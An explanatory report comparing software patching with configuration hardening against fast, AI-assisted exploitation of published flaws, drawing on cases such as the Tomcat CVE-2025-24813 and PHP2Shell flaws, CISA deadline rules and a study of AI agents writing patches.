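# Configuration Hardening Versus Patching Against Cheap Automated Exploitation

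## How a public exploit becomes a break-in, and two ways to stop it

Intruders often break into computer systems through flaws that the software's maker has already announced. The owner of an affected machine can install a patch, which changes the software to remove the flaw. The owner can instead change the software's settings or the network around it to remove something the attack needs, for example by turning off an unused feature, requiring a login, or blocking access with a firewall. This is called configuration hardening. Both practices are old and ordinary, but the choice between them matters more now that AI agents, meaning models that run tools and act in repeated steps with little human direction, can try many published exploits against many systems for a few dollars or less each.

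### From disclosure to attack

Researchers report most flaws privately to the vendor, which confirms the problem and prepares a patch. During this process, the flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, its identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the catalogue and describes the process in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. A numbering authority, which can be the vendor, reserves a number and later publishes the entry with a description and at least one public reference. The US National Vulnerability Database then picks up the entry and adds details such as a severity score.

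Attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day, when it is disclosed. Risk usually rises at this point because attackers become more likely to develop exploits, according to *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST. Sometimes a researcher has already done this work for them by publishing a proof of concept, which is code or instructions showing that the flaw can be exploited. According to CISA, a public proof of concept can make attacks more likely, but it does not mean that anyone has attacked or will.

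A proof of concept that works on a machine its writer set up may fail on a stranger's server, which may run a different version, sit behind a gateway, or have the relevant feature switched off. Anything that must be true of the target for the exploit to work is a precondition, and the attacker often learns whether the preconditions hold only by trying. Many serious break-ins also need an exploit chain, a series of steps (often through several flaws) that must all work.

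### What the public labels measure

New flaws appear faster than anyone can study them, so defenders rely on a few public labels. The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Sophos' *Prioritizing Patching* lists the inputs to the score: whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs, whether a user must act, and how much damage it does. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) statistically estimates the chance that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days.

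The third label is a listing in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence of exploitation. CISA does not count scanning or research as exploitation, but it does count attempts that failed because the target was not vulnerable or was a honeypot (a decoy machine). A KEV entry is therefore stronger evidence that attackers are using an exploit than that they are succeeding against ordinary installations.

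In *KEVology*, Beardsley, a former head of the KEV section at CISA, warns against reading the KEV catalogue as a list of the worst flaws or a complete list of exploited ones. He also shows that ready-made attack tools often appeared days, weeks or even years before a flaw's KEV entry, though for one flaw the CVE record, the KEV entry and a public tool all appeared on the same day.

All these labels describe a flaw in general, not how a particular server is set up. CVSS only recently added a field for this, called Attack Requirements, in version 4.0. It marks whether the target must have specific conditions in place. Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* gives the example of a file-transfer product that an attacker can exploit only if its owner has allowed a protocol that is not accessible by default.

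### What an attack needs

The table lists the conditions behind a typical break-in through a public exploit. The first four let the attacker into one machine, and the fifth turns that access into a larger incident.

| Condition | Effect of a patch | Hardening that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs a vulnerable version | Removes it | None, short of uninstalling the software |
| The attacker can reach the service | None | A firewall rule, or taking the service off the internet |
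| The vulnerable feature is on | None | Leaving a default-off feature off, or switching off one that nobody uses |
| The attacker needs no login, or has a stolen one | None, unless the flaw is in the login check itself | A login gateway, a second login factor, fewer privileges per account |
| There is a route onward from the machine | None | Segmentation and outbound filtering |

Segmentation means dividing a network so that one compromised machine cannot reach the rest. Outbound filtering limits the connections a server may open to the outside.

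Patching helps in only one of the five rows, but that is enough to keep an exploit out, because an attacker needs all of the first four conditions at once. The condition a patch removes is also the one that every exploit for the flaw shares. Souppaya and Scarfone point out that patching, updating or upgrading are the only responses that can eliminate a flaw completely without taking functionality away. Switching off the vulnerable feature also works for people who can do without it.

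Hardening can protect against more flaws than patching does. A patch fixes the flaws its makers knew about, while a login gateway restricts access to every flaw in the software behind it, including those that nobody has reported yet. The gateway is therefore a shared barrier, whereas a setting that disables one obscure function may be a flaw-specific barrier that blocks a single exploit. The weakness of a shared barrier is that an attacker who uses a stolen password or exploits a flaw in the gateway gets past the protection for everything behind it.

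The fifth row matters because limits on where a compromised machine can connect still constrain an intruder who got in before the patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that patching rarely removes an intruder who is already inside.

### One flaw, three servers

Tomcat is open-source server software for Java web applications, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation. The flaw CVE-2025-24813 involves its default servlet, the component that serves static files such as images. According to Tomcat's security page for the 11.x series, the project received a report of the flaw on 13 January 2025, released a fix on 10 February, and made the flaw public on 10 March. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 1 April, with a deadline of 22 April for federal agencies, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-24813*. Anyone who installed new Tomcat releases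 as they appeared was protected from this flaw four weeks before it was made public.

In the worst case an attacker could run code of their own on the server. Apache Tomcat lists four conditions for that, all of which had to hold:

- writing was enabled for the default servlet, which is off by default;
- the server accepted partial uploads (files sent in pieces), which is on by default;
- the application saved its users' sessions to files, in Tomcat's default location;
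- the application included a code library that an attacker could abuse when the server turned stored data back into live program objects.

A separate list of conditions covers a lesser attack, reading or tampering with sensitive uploaded files. It shares the first two conditions and adds three more: the site kept sensitive uploads in a folder beneath a public upload folder, the attacker knew the file names, and those files had also arrived as partial uploads. CERT-EU (2025), the security team for the EU's institutions, repeats only the first two for this attack and notes that researchers dispute the other three. The dispute does not affect the write setting.

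Now take three servers. One runs a fixed version. For this flaw its settings are irrelevant, because the faulty code is gone.

The next server runs a vulnerable version of Tomcat with default settings. The faulty code is still there, and a scanner that checks version numbers will correctly flag it. But writing is disabled, so Tomcat rejects the requests that either attack depends on. The exploit will fail however often an attacker sends it, as long as that setting doesn't change.

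The last server needs attention today because it also runs a vulnerable version and somebody has turned writing on, perhaps years ago so that an application could accept uploads. The code-execution attack still might not work. The default settings meet the second condition, but the remaining two depend on how the developers built the application. The administrator may not know whether the application meets them, and any protection that comes from the developers' choice of libraries is unplanned.

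The public labels look the same for all three. CERT-EU gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-24813* shows that the older version of the score describes a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user action. That entry also gives an EPSS estimate of about 0.94, higher than for 99.9% of flaws. Only the CVSS 4.0 version gives any sign of the default-off feature, by marking Attack Requirements as present. The flaw also passes Beardsley's test for KEV entries suited to immediate entry, because the test relies on CVSS fields that do not show whether a feature is optional. In January 2026, 483 of 1,488 KEV entries passed that test.

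Patching had two problems. In the public announcement, *CVE-2025-24813*, Thomas (2025) told users of the 9.0 series to upgrade to 9.0.98 but also listed that version as affected. The correct version was 9.0.99, so an administrator who followed the instruction exactly stayed vulnerable and had only the write setting for protection. MITRE's official CVE record, also titled *CVE-2025-24813*, lists versions 8.5.0 to 8.5.100 as affected too. Those versions had already reached end of life, so their users had to move to a newer series or rely on configuration.

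Hardening in this case mostly means keeping a good default. Tomcat behaves as read-only even though the setting is missing from its configuration file. A rule from a Tomcat 9 hardening guide, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), requires administrators to add the setting anyway, to be assured that the server is operating as required.

### The same software, other flaws

A single example can flatter either side, and this one flatters hardening. Tomcat's wider record is more mixed.

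Keeping writes disabled protected against more than one Apache Tomcat flaw. CVE-2024-50379, made public in December 2024, also allowed code execution only with writes enabled, and only on certain file systems. The first fix was incomplete, and some users with writes enabled had to check a Java setting as well as upgrade. CVE-2025-55752, from October 2025, could lead to code execution only if the server accepted uploads. But it also let attackers bypass access rules, which keeping writes disabled did not prevent.

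In other cases, the flaw was in the barrier itself. Under CVE-2026-43512, made public in May 2026, a Tomcat server that required one particular type of login could admit users it had no record of. Under CVE-2026-55956, made public a month later, Tomcat ignored the part of an access rule for the default servlet that specified which types of request the rule covered. Requiring that login or writing such rules was a sensible way to harden a server, but administrators who did so still needed the patch.

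A flaw can also become public before its fix is released. Apache Tomcat disclosed CVE-2026-66299, a way to crash the server through a bundled chat example, on 28 July 2026, three weeks before the release date of the version that fixed it. Users who had followed the standing advice to delete the example applications were never affected. On 19 November 2026 the project disclosed CVE-2026-133325, a critical flaw that let an outsider's machine join a group of Tomcat servers secured with a particular encryption setup. It published the notice before the fixed release and advised users to switch to an older version of the encryption protocol in the meantime. In the 11.x series the flaw affects only 11.0.28 and 11.0.29, so the 11.x users exposed to it were those who had updated promptly.

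### What the dispute is about

Hardly anyone proposes only hardening or only patching. Souppaya and Scarfone treat patching, disabling a vulnerable feature, firewalls and segmentation as ways to mitigate the same risk, and they recommend removing unneeded features partly because it can reduce the amount of patching. They also note that patching often has to wait because there may be no patch yet, the vendor may have dropped the product, or the organisation may need a scheduled outage, time for tests or a manufacturer's certification. Testing a patch before installing it lowers the chance of breaking something but gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

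The practical dispute is about priority and reliance. Priority is whether an organisation with a backlog of both patches and loose settings should spend its next hour of work on patching or on tightening settings. Reliance is how far it can depend on one of these measures while the other is pending. A defender could reasonably put patching first and still rely on a setting for a week while the patch is pending.

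US government guidance differs on whether a mitigation can replace a patch. CISA has described mitigations as temporary and advised users to move from a workaround to an official patch once one exists. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is more permissive. It tells providers to assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless there is evidence otherwise, but it does not require full remediation once a provider has mitigated a flaw so that it is no longer automatable or no longer reachable from the internet. FedRAMP's notice responds to a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, which sets federal patching deadlines based partly on exposure. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the deadlines range from 3 to 60 days and that taking a system off the internet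 can change which deadline applies. Agencies must begin working to those deadlines on 7 December 2026.

Relying on a patch or a setting also requires that it stay in place. Restoring an old backup can bring back an unpatched version, and Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing a patch can inadvertently change existing security settings. In the Tomcat case, an administrator who relies on writing being off by default has to know that nobody has turned it on since the last check.

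## The case for patching faster

The argument for patching starts with how little most defenders know about a flaw on the day it becomes public. To block an exploit with a setting, an administrator has to know what the exploit depends on, while patching only requires knowing which version is installed and which version has the fix.

Anyone who installed the fixed version of Tomcat could ignore the dispute over what the less severe attack on its upload flaw requires. Their servers should also be safe if someone later finds a new way to exploit the same faulty code.

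A patch is also easier to check than a hardened configuration. An inventory tool can collect version numbers from thousands of machines overnight, and an auditor can compare them with the vendor's list of fixed releases. This works only if the list is right, and Tomcat's announcement contained one wrong version number. To check a configuration, someone has to know which settings matter for each flaw, read them on every machine, and read them again after every change.

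*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, advises organisations to set strict patching targets and to require a formal, documented acceptance of the risk for every exception. It also recommends login gateways and segmentation, on the assumption that attackers will get through somewhere.

### Deadlines for US agencies

US agencies already had deadlines for fixing flaws in internet-facing systems before the KEV catalogue existed. In November 2021 CISA launched the catalogue with Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, which set deadlines for every flaw in it. By default, agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw if its CVE number dated from 2021 or later, and six months if it was older. CISA could set different deadlines for individual flaws, and gave agencies three weeks for the Tomcat flaw. Agencies had to report their progress but faced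 no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The directive that CISA issued in June 2026, BOD 26-04, revoked and replaced that one. One reason that CISA (2026) gave was that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks. The new deadlines depend on four facts: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, and whether success gives them total or only partial control of the software. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all sixteen combinations, which reduce to this:

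| Deadline | Flaw in the KEV catalogue | Flaw not in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Total control, and the machine is exposed or the attack automatable | Never |
| 3 days | Partial control, exposed and automatable | Total control, exposed and automatable |
| 14 days | All other cases | Exposed, and either automatable or total control, but not both |
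| 60 days | Never | Exposed with neither of those, or unexposed but automatable |
| Next major upgrade | Never | Neither exposed nor automatable |

Agencies therefore have at most two weeks to fix any KEV flaw. They would have three days to fix an internet-facing Tomcat server with the upload flaw if CISA counts the ability to run code as total control. None of the four facts concerns optional features, so the deadline in the table is the same whether uploads are on or off.

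According to Tenable, CISA found that only 1% of flaw instances (one flaw on one machine) at one large civilian agency had the shortest deadline, 3 days, and that over 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Taking a system off the public internet can extend the deadline from 3 days to 60 for an automatable, total-control flaw that is not in the KEV catalogue. If the same kind of flaw is in the catalogue, which puts it in the most dangerous class, CISA gives no extra time for this hardening and the deadline stays at 3 days.

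Agencies also have to work out which row applies. CISA has published the necessary ratings for only 45.8% of CVEs, according to Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells ratings for the rest.

### How the race is going

Most organisations are far from patching within three days. The most quoted figures come from three sources. Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report, and WWT, an IT services firm, quotes the main findings of the 2026 edition. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by the security company Qualys, analyses more than a billion records of KEV flaws on individual machines at over 10,000 organisations. Mandiant estimates how soon attackers first exploit a flaw. Its latest figure is in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, and its earlier ones are in Help Net Security's *Attackers are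 handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a KEV flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of KEV flaws that organisations fixed fully (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Share of KEV flaw instances still open after a week (Qualys) | 56% in 2022 | 63% in 2025 |
| Mean time from patch to first exploitation (Mandiant) | 63 days in 2018 | −7 days in 2025 |

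Defenders fell behind even though they did more work. The organisations in the Qualys data closed 473 million flaw instances in 2025, up from 73 million in 2022, though part of that growth came from wider coverage. Verizon found that the median organisation had 50% more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier. It says organisations fall behind because they often have more flaws than they have time to patch, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026).

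Verizon says organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of KEV flaws, while Qualys found just 12% of instances still open after 90 days. The figures probably differ because Verizon counts fully fixed flaws and Qualys counts individual instances. A company that patches 95 of its 100 affected servers has closed 95% of the instances but has not fully fixed the flaw, and an attacker who can try every server with little effort will find the other five. The two sources are not independent, because Verizon's report cites the Qualys study and the two companies worked together on the analysis. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has an interest in the finding that people are too slow.

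Verizon found that exploiting a flaw was the first step in 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen credentials. This is good evidence that flaws matter, but weaker evidence for patching faster, because the 31% does not separate flaws that had a patch at the time from flaws that had none.

### How an average can be negative

Time to exploit is the number of days from the patch to the first known exploitation, so it is negative when the attack comes first. A few very early attacks can make the average negative. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 5, 10, 20 and 30 days after the patch, and a fifth 100 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but fast patching would have beaten the attackers in four of the five cases.

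Qualys lists real examples of such early attacks. Attackers exploited a Windows kernel flaw 182 days before its disclosure and a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR 110 days before. Google Cloud interprets the mean of −7 as showing that exploitation before a patch is now routine. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the mean without knowing how widely the individual values vary.

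The Qualys study covers 52 KEV flaws with a confirmed date of first exploitation. Attackers exploited 26 of them before disclosure and three more on the day of disclosure. Qualys chose these flaws because their timelines were complete, and it acknowledges that the sample may lean towards high-profile cases.

Its headline result is that the average organisation patched more slowly than attackers exploited in 88% of the 52 cases, or about 46 flaws. For 29 of those, attackers had started by the day of disclosure, so no patching speed could have stopped them in time. That leaves 23 of the 52 flaws where speed could matter, and the average organisation patched about 17 of them too late and 6 in time. That is still a poor record, but faster patching could improve it.

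The Mandiant mean has two other gaps. It covers only exploited flaws, and attackers never exploit the great majority. (The 2024 figure, −1 day, is based on 112 flaws.) It is also based on the first attack anywhere in the world, which for most organisations is not the attack that matters. In 2025, at least two groups exploited Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch and three more did so afterwards, Help Net Security reports. Any organisation that patched at once was safe from the later three, unless one of the first two had already broken in.

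The best argument in the Qualys data for patching faster is how long organisations took to patch after disclosure. The WinRAR attackers had a head start of 110 days before disclosure, and the average organisation then took another 137 days to patch, so more than half of the exposure came after a fix was available. With IOS XE, the software on many Cisco routers and switches, the head start was 30 days and the average organisation took 263 days to patch.

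### The PHP flaws of October 2026

None of this answers the main objection, that patching faster doesn't help before a patch exists. In October 2026, a large part of the web had no patch available for about a day, and perhaps longer.

Roughly 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use PHP. In August, researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, with help from an OpenAI project, found two flaws in PHP that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, affected every version released in the past decade. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that PHP's maintainers planned to publish patches on 21 October, but someone leaked details on the Hacker News forum the day before.

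At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws before they were disclosed. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an account by CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief. One of Amazon's honeypots recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before disclosure, from an address on a commercial anonymising network. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details. More attempts followed in the early hours of 21 October, about twelve hours before the patches, and they varied enough to suggest several attackers. Moses says it is unclear whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system.

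Until the patches came out, the surest protection was to make the server unreachable. French public administrations, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the University of Vienna all took websites offline. This is an extreme form of hardening, because it also shuts out legitimate users. People also suggested milder measures, such as switching off the feature that tracks upload progress. Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP core developer, replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP", although no patch was available yet. Banyard knew the unpublished details of the flaw, and the people proposing settings did not. Without those details, administrators can't tell whether a change of settings will protect them.

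A site that updated within an hour of the patches' release would have avoided nearly all the exploitation attempts. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said it saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and then millions.

Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded, however. A week later Wiz had seen only a limited number of attempts and knew of no public exploit that worked against servers in general. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described the same pattern. Tsai passes on one explanation, which is that the attack has to hit the same slot on the server more than once. This is feasible on a quiet test machine, but on a busy site other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

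The confirmed successes came soon after the patch. One was against a honeypot running PHP 8.4.26, one release before the fixed version. On 25 October the security firm Dream found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign that had combined PHP2Shell with an operating system flaw to take full control of 25 servers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. Those break-ins happened within four days of the patch, or possibly before it. An organisation that met a three-day deadline would have finished patching by 24 October, while one that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have finished in early December.

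Users could do nothing about the longest delay. A small group of PHP maintainers had known of the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Missing patches and too many flaws

Some systems never get a patch. PHP's maintainers fixed versions 8.2 and later, so anyone on 8.1 or older, including all of PHP 5 and 7, has to move to a newer version. For an old application, that can mean rewriting code, and advice to patch faster doesn't help its owner until that work is done. People running the old Tomcat releases are in the same position.

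Organizations have more patches to install. The incident-response association FIRST had projected about 59,000 new CVEs for 2026, but the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026). Much of the growth comes from AI systems that search for flaws, and fixes have not kept pace. WWT cites an early count from Anthropic of 1,094 confirmed serious flaws in open-source projects, of which 75 had patches. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

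The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy in which prices rise while output stands still, and notes that the backlog has forced some programmes that invite flaw reports to close, including the one for the widely used tool cURL. Cisco now groups the flaws it publishes by type and releases them twice a month.

Software that updates itself can install a patch well within twenty hours of its release, so fast exploitation doesn't make patching a lost cause, as some people conclude. SecurityWeek's *Is Patching Dead?*, an opinion piece by a marketing executive at a security vendor, tells defenders that they "cannot out-patch a machine" that writes a working exploit in twenty hours. The figure comes from a case in March 2026, when the security firm Sysdig saw attackers exploit a flaw within 20 hours of its publication, although nobody had released a proof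 of concept. The argument does work against patching that waits for a meeting and a maintenance window, as a lot of patching does.

### Automatic updates and AI-written patches

Supporters of patching reply that defenders can automate more of the patching process too. There are two delays to shorten, one before a patch exists and one before people install it.

Automatic updates deal with the second. By 22 October the hosting company DreamHost had applied the official PHP updates across its whole network, so its customers did not have to act. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) argues that most instances of high-risk flaws are on non-critical endpoints, such as ordinary office computers, which suit automated patching. That would save people a lot of work, but it would do less for the machines attackers value most. Google Cloud notes that spies deliberately target routers and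 remote-access gateways, which usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. Owners hesitate to let such equipment update itself because a patch that breaks it can cut off a whole office.

AI-written patches could shorten the first delay. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), researchers at Georgia Tech tested ten combinations of AI model and agent software on 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects. The crashes came from flaws planted by the organisers of a US government competition. Each agent received the code, the input that triggered the crash and the crash log, and had three attempts to write a patch. An automated check then compiled the patched program, ran the project's tests and tried the crash-triggering input again. The researchers also reviewed all 630 results by hand.

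The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent on the same set. That is fast progress, and the models tested date from February 2026, several releases ago. But some patches passed every automated check and were still wrong. These made up about 20% of the passing patches for the best combinations and about 40% for the weakest. A typical combination produced 14 or 15 of them.

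Not all of the bad patches left the flaw open. The researchers found 145 of them and sorted them by type of error, sometimes putting one patch under several headings:

- 55 changed what the program normally does, often while fixing the flaw;
- 38 stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the real mistake was in the sum that set its size;
- 28 added a safety check that was too weak or incomplete;
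- 15 relied on the wrong function or data type, in some cases trusting a value that the attacker controls;
- 15 chose the wrong kind of protection;
- 4 divided the reviewers.

More than half, then, had something wrong with the repair itself. An administrator who installed one would have a new version number but might still have the flaw, which undermines the claim that patches are easy to check. One of the planted flaws was a variant of a well-known hole in the logging library Log4j. Many agents restricted a risky lookup feature to an approved list of protocols, but the correct patch was to switch the feature off entirely, which was also the correct way to harden the configuration.

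Patches improved when several agents wrote candidates and another model chose among them. The chosen patches were best on average with three candidates, and adding more brought no reliable gain. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

The test may also have favoured the agents, because all 63 of Team Atlanta's cases were crashes. Czarniak notes that AI agents do well on flaws with an obvious signal, such as a crash, and badly on flaws such as a login check that admits the wrong person, because recognising those requires knowing what the system's owner intended. A faulty login check may produce no crash to replay, so a maintainer would have even less evidence for judging a patch than the automated check that let those 145 patches through.

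## The case for hardening first

For about a day in October 2026, everyone who ran PHP had a publicly known flaw and no patch for it. Advocates of hardening first plan for days like that. They assume that an exploit will eventually work against any software they run, so they remove the other things an attacker needs beforehand.

Dick O'Brien, an intelligence analyst at the security company Symantec, argued for mitigation over patching at a conference in Dublin on 11 November. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) quotes him as saying that organisations "can't patch their way out of AI". He wants security teams to track their average time to mitigate instead of their average time to patch. A team can't install a patch until it exists, whereas a firewall rule added years before anyone finds the flaw reduces the time to mitigate to zero.

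His evidence includes the Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard that tracks the time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation. The average fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026, and the clock's operators project one minute for 2027. That projection extrapolates the trend, and the average, like Mandiant's figure, leaves out the many flaws that attackers never exploit. O'Brien doesn't really need the projection, because one day is already far less than the 43 days that the median organisation in Verizon's data takes to fix a KEV flaw.

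The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the SANS Institute, which sells security training, made a similar case in an April paper with two other groups. According to the SANS Institute (2026), more than 60 people contributed to the paper and more than 250 security chiefs reviewed it, all in one weekend. The May edition, *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), warns that defenders "can no longer assume a patch will be ready in time".

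Their timetable is less favourable to hardening than that sentence. They rate preparing for continuous patching as critical, and want organisations to start this week and finish within 45 days. They rate hardening one level lower, and want organisations to start this month and finish within six months. This was partly because Anthropic had just given selected software makers early access to Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, and the contributors expected a flood of patches.

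Martin Lee of Talos, the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, makes a narrower claim in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026). He recommends network barriers for systems that nobody can patch, but writes that where an approved patch exists, applying it "remains the best option".

O'Brien and Lee both work for companies that profit from the argument. Symantec sells products for several of the measures O'Brien recommends, and Cisco sells the kind of firewall Lee recommends. Lee's preference for patches deserves more weight because his employer sells firewalls. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has nothing to sell and agrees with part of the case. In the Risky Business podcast episode *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, he argued that patching faster won't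 be enough on its own, and that organisations also need to put less of their equipment on the internet.

### Work that can come before disclosure

O'Brien lists five things that a security team can do before it hears of a flaw:

- block programs that behave suspiciously;
- let only approved programs run;
- give every AI agent and access token as few privileges as possible;
- inspect data before it leaves a device;
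- tie every action by an AI agent to a named person.

The list mixes hardening with monitoring. Tying an agent's actions to a person helps investigators after an attack, but it removes nothing that an outsider's exploit needs. Approving programs and cutting privileges are closer to what hardening usually means in this dispute.

Someone who removes every unused feature in advance also doesn't need to know which of them the next exploit will depend on. Tomcat users who had already deleted the example applications, for instance, weren't exposed to the flaw in the chat example.

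But hardening only stops an exploit if the administrator happens to have removed something the exploit needs, which looks unlikely with PHP. A public website has to accept requests from strangers, and if Banyard was right that only a patch would help, earlier hardening would not have protected an ordinary site.

Settings made in advance also work while the staff are asleep. In September 2026, attackers used AI agents to carry out the later stages of a break-in at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure. Symantec's analysis of the institute's report puts detection at 19 minutes, but the response did not begin for 19 hours, and containing the attack took another nine hours. O'Brien concludes that people can't compete with attacks at machine speed. These times suggest putting the effort into hardening, because better detection could have saved at most 19 minutes, while a network rule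 limiting where the intruder could go would have applied for the whole period.

The joint paper allows six months for hardening, which is another reason to start early. Installing a patch can take minutes, but dividing a large network takes months, so a team can't do it in the week after a disclosure. A team that always puts the next patch first may never begin, because new patches keep arriving. This seems to be the best reason to spend some of the next hour on hardening even when patches are waiting.

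### One barrier in front of many flaws

Suppose an organisation runs 20 internal web applications, and each year researchers find three flaws in each that would let in an outsider without a login. Staff then have 60 patches to install each year, and an attacker could exploit any of the flaws before they patch it. Putting all 20 applications behind a login gateway wouldn't reduce the number of patches, but an outsider would need a stolen login or a flaw in the gateway to exploit any of the 60 flaws, or any that nobody has found yet.

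This advantage grows when attackers combine flaws. O'Brien says that the most capable models can chain minor flaws into a working attack in ways that people could not. Because of the same concern, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised organisations to consider installing every patch regardless of severity. That is sensible but a lot of work, and organisations that patch selectively have to guess which minor flaws matter. A barrier across every route into a system stops the chain without that guesswork.

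Removing software also protects against its unknown flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends smaller operating system images and fewer third-party libraries, partly because software that isn't installed doesn't need patching. Linux kernel developers have begun removing code because they worry about AI-driven searches for flaws. Removal may be the most attractive kind of hardening for an organisation with a patching backlog, because it shortens the backlog.

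The Cloud Security Alliance credits outbound filtering with blocking every public exploit for the Log4j flaw. It also says that exploits now arrive much sooner than they used to, but the harm from them has not risen in proportion, and that many of the most serious recent incidents involved misused credentials, deceived employees or compromised software supply chains. Patching does not stop an attacker from using a stolen password, but multi-factor authentication or network segmentation limits some of these attacks.

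Verizon's figures seem to show the opposite, with exploited flaws starting more than twice as many breaches as stolen credentials. Both could be right, because Verizon counts breaches of every size, while the Cloud Security Alliance's claim covers only the most consequential ones. But the Alliance gives no count, so its claim is an informed impression rather than a measurement like Verizon's.

### Systems that will never get a patch

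Lee is writing about operational technology, the computers that run things like medical equipment, building controls and chemical plants. Often these systems are certified only for a fixed set of software that the owner can't easily change, or depend on products that their makers no longer support.

His method starts with an inventory, since owners often don't know what old equipment they have. They then move each vulnerable machine onto a small private network where only authorised devices may connect. This suits operational technology because an industrial controller may exchange data with only a handful of other machines, so the list of permitted connections is short and rarely changes. Finally, a firewall in front of the machine inspects incoming traffic and blocks attempts to exploit the machine, which vendors call virtual patching.

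A private network can protect a system even when nobody knows the flaw, because it allows only connections on a permitted list. A virtual patch relies on a firewall rule that recognises the attack. Someone must first study the flaw and write that rule, so the owner waits for it much as other people wait for a patch.

Lee's method works less well for other unpatchable systems. A company whose website still runs on PHP 7 has no patch for PHP2Shell either, but it can't limit connections to a short list because the site has to accept visitors from anywhere. Apart from moving to a supported version, its main remaining defense is the firewall rule.

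Lee also doubts that complete disconnection will last, because staff and contractors look for shortcuts and temporary links for moving data tend to become semi-permanent. Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of 'wave of patches'* reports that the NCSC wants owners to replace unsupported systems if they can't bring them back into support. On that view, barriers around an old machine are a temporary measure until it is replaced.

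### Safe defaults from the maker

The argument also applies to software makers, because many users never change a setting and so get only the hardening the maker chose. CISA's secure-by-design guidance, first published with partner agencies in 2023, recommends that makers ship products that are secure out of the box at no extra charge. It also recommends replacing hardening guides, which tell customers how to lock a product down, with "loosening guides" that explain the risk of relaxing each setting.

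In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) repeated the demand in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, writing that secure defaults "must become standard practice". Tomcat's write setting shows why, since its default protected administrators who had never heard of the setting.

Newer software often lacks such defaults. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI models to outside tools such as databases and calendars. An MCP server is a program that makes a tool available through the protocol. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the records of all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 of them for patterns linked to eight kinds of weakness.

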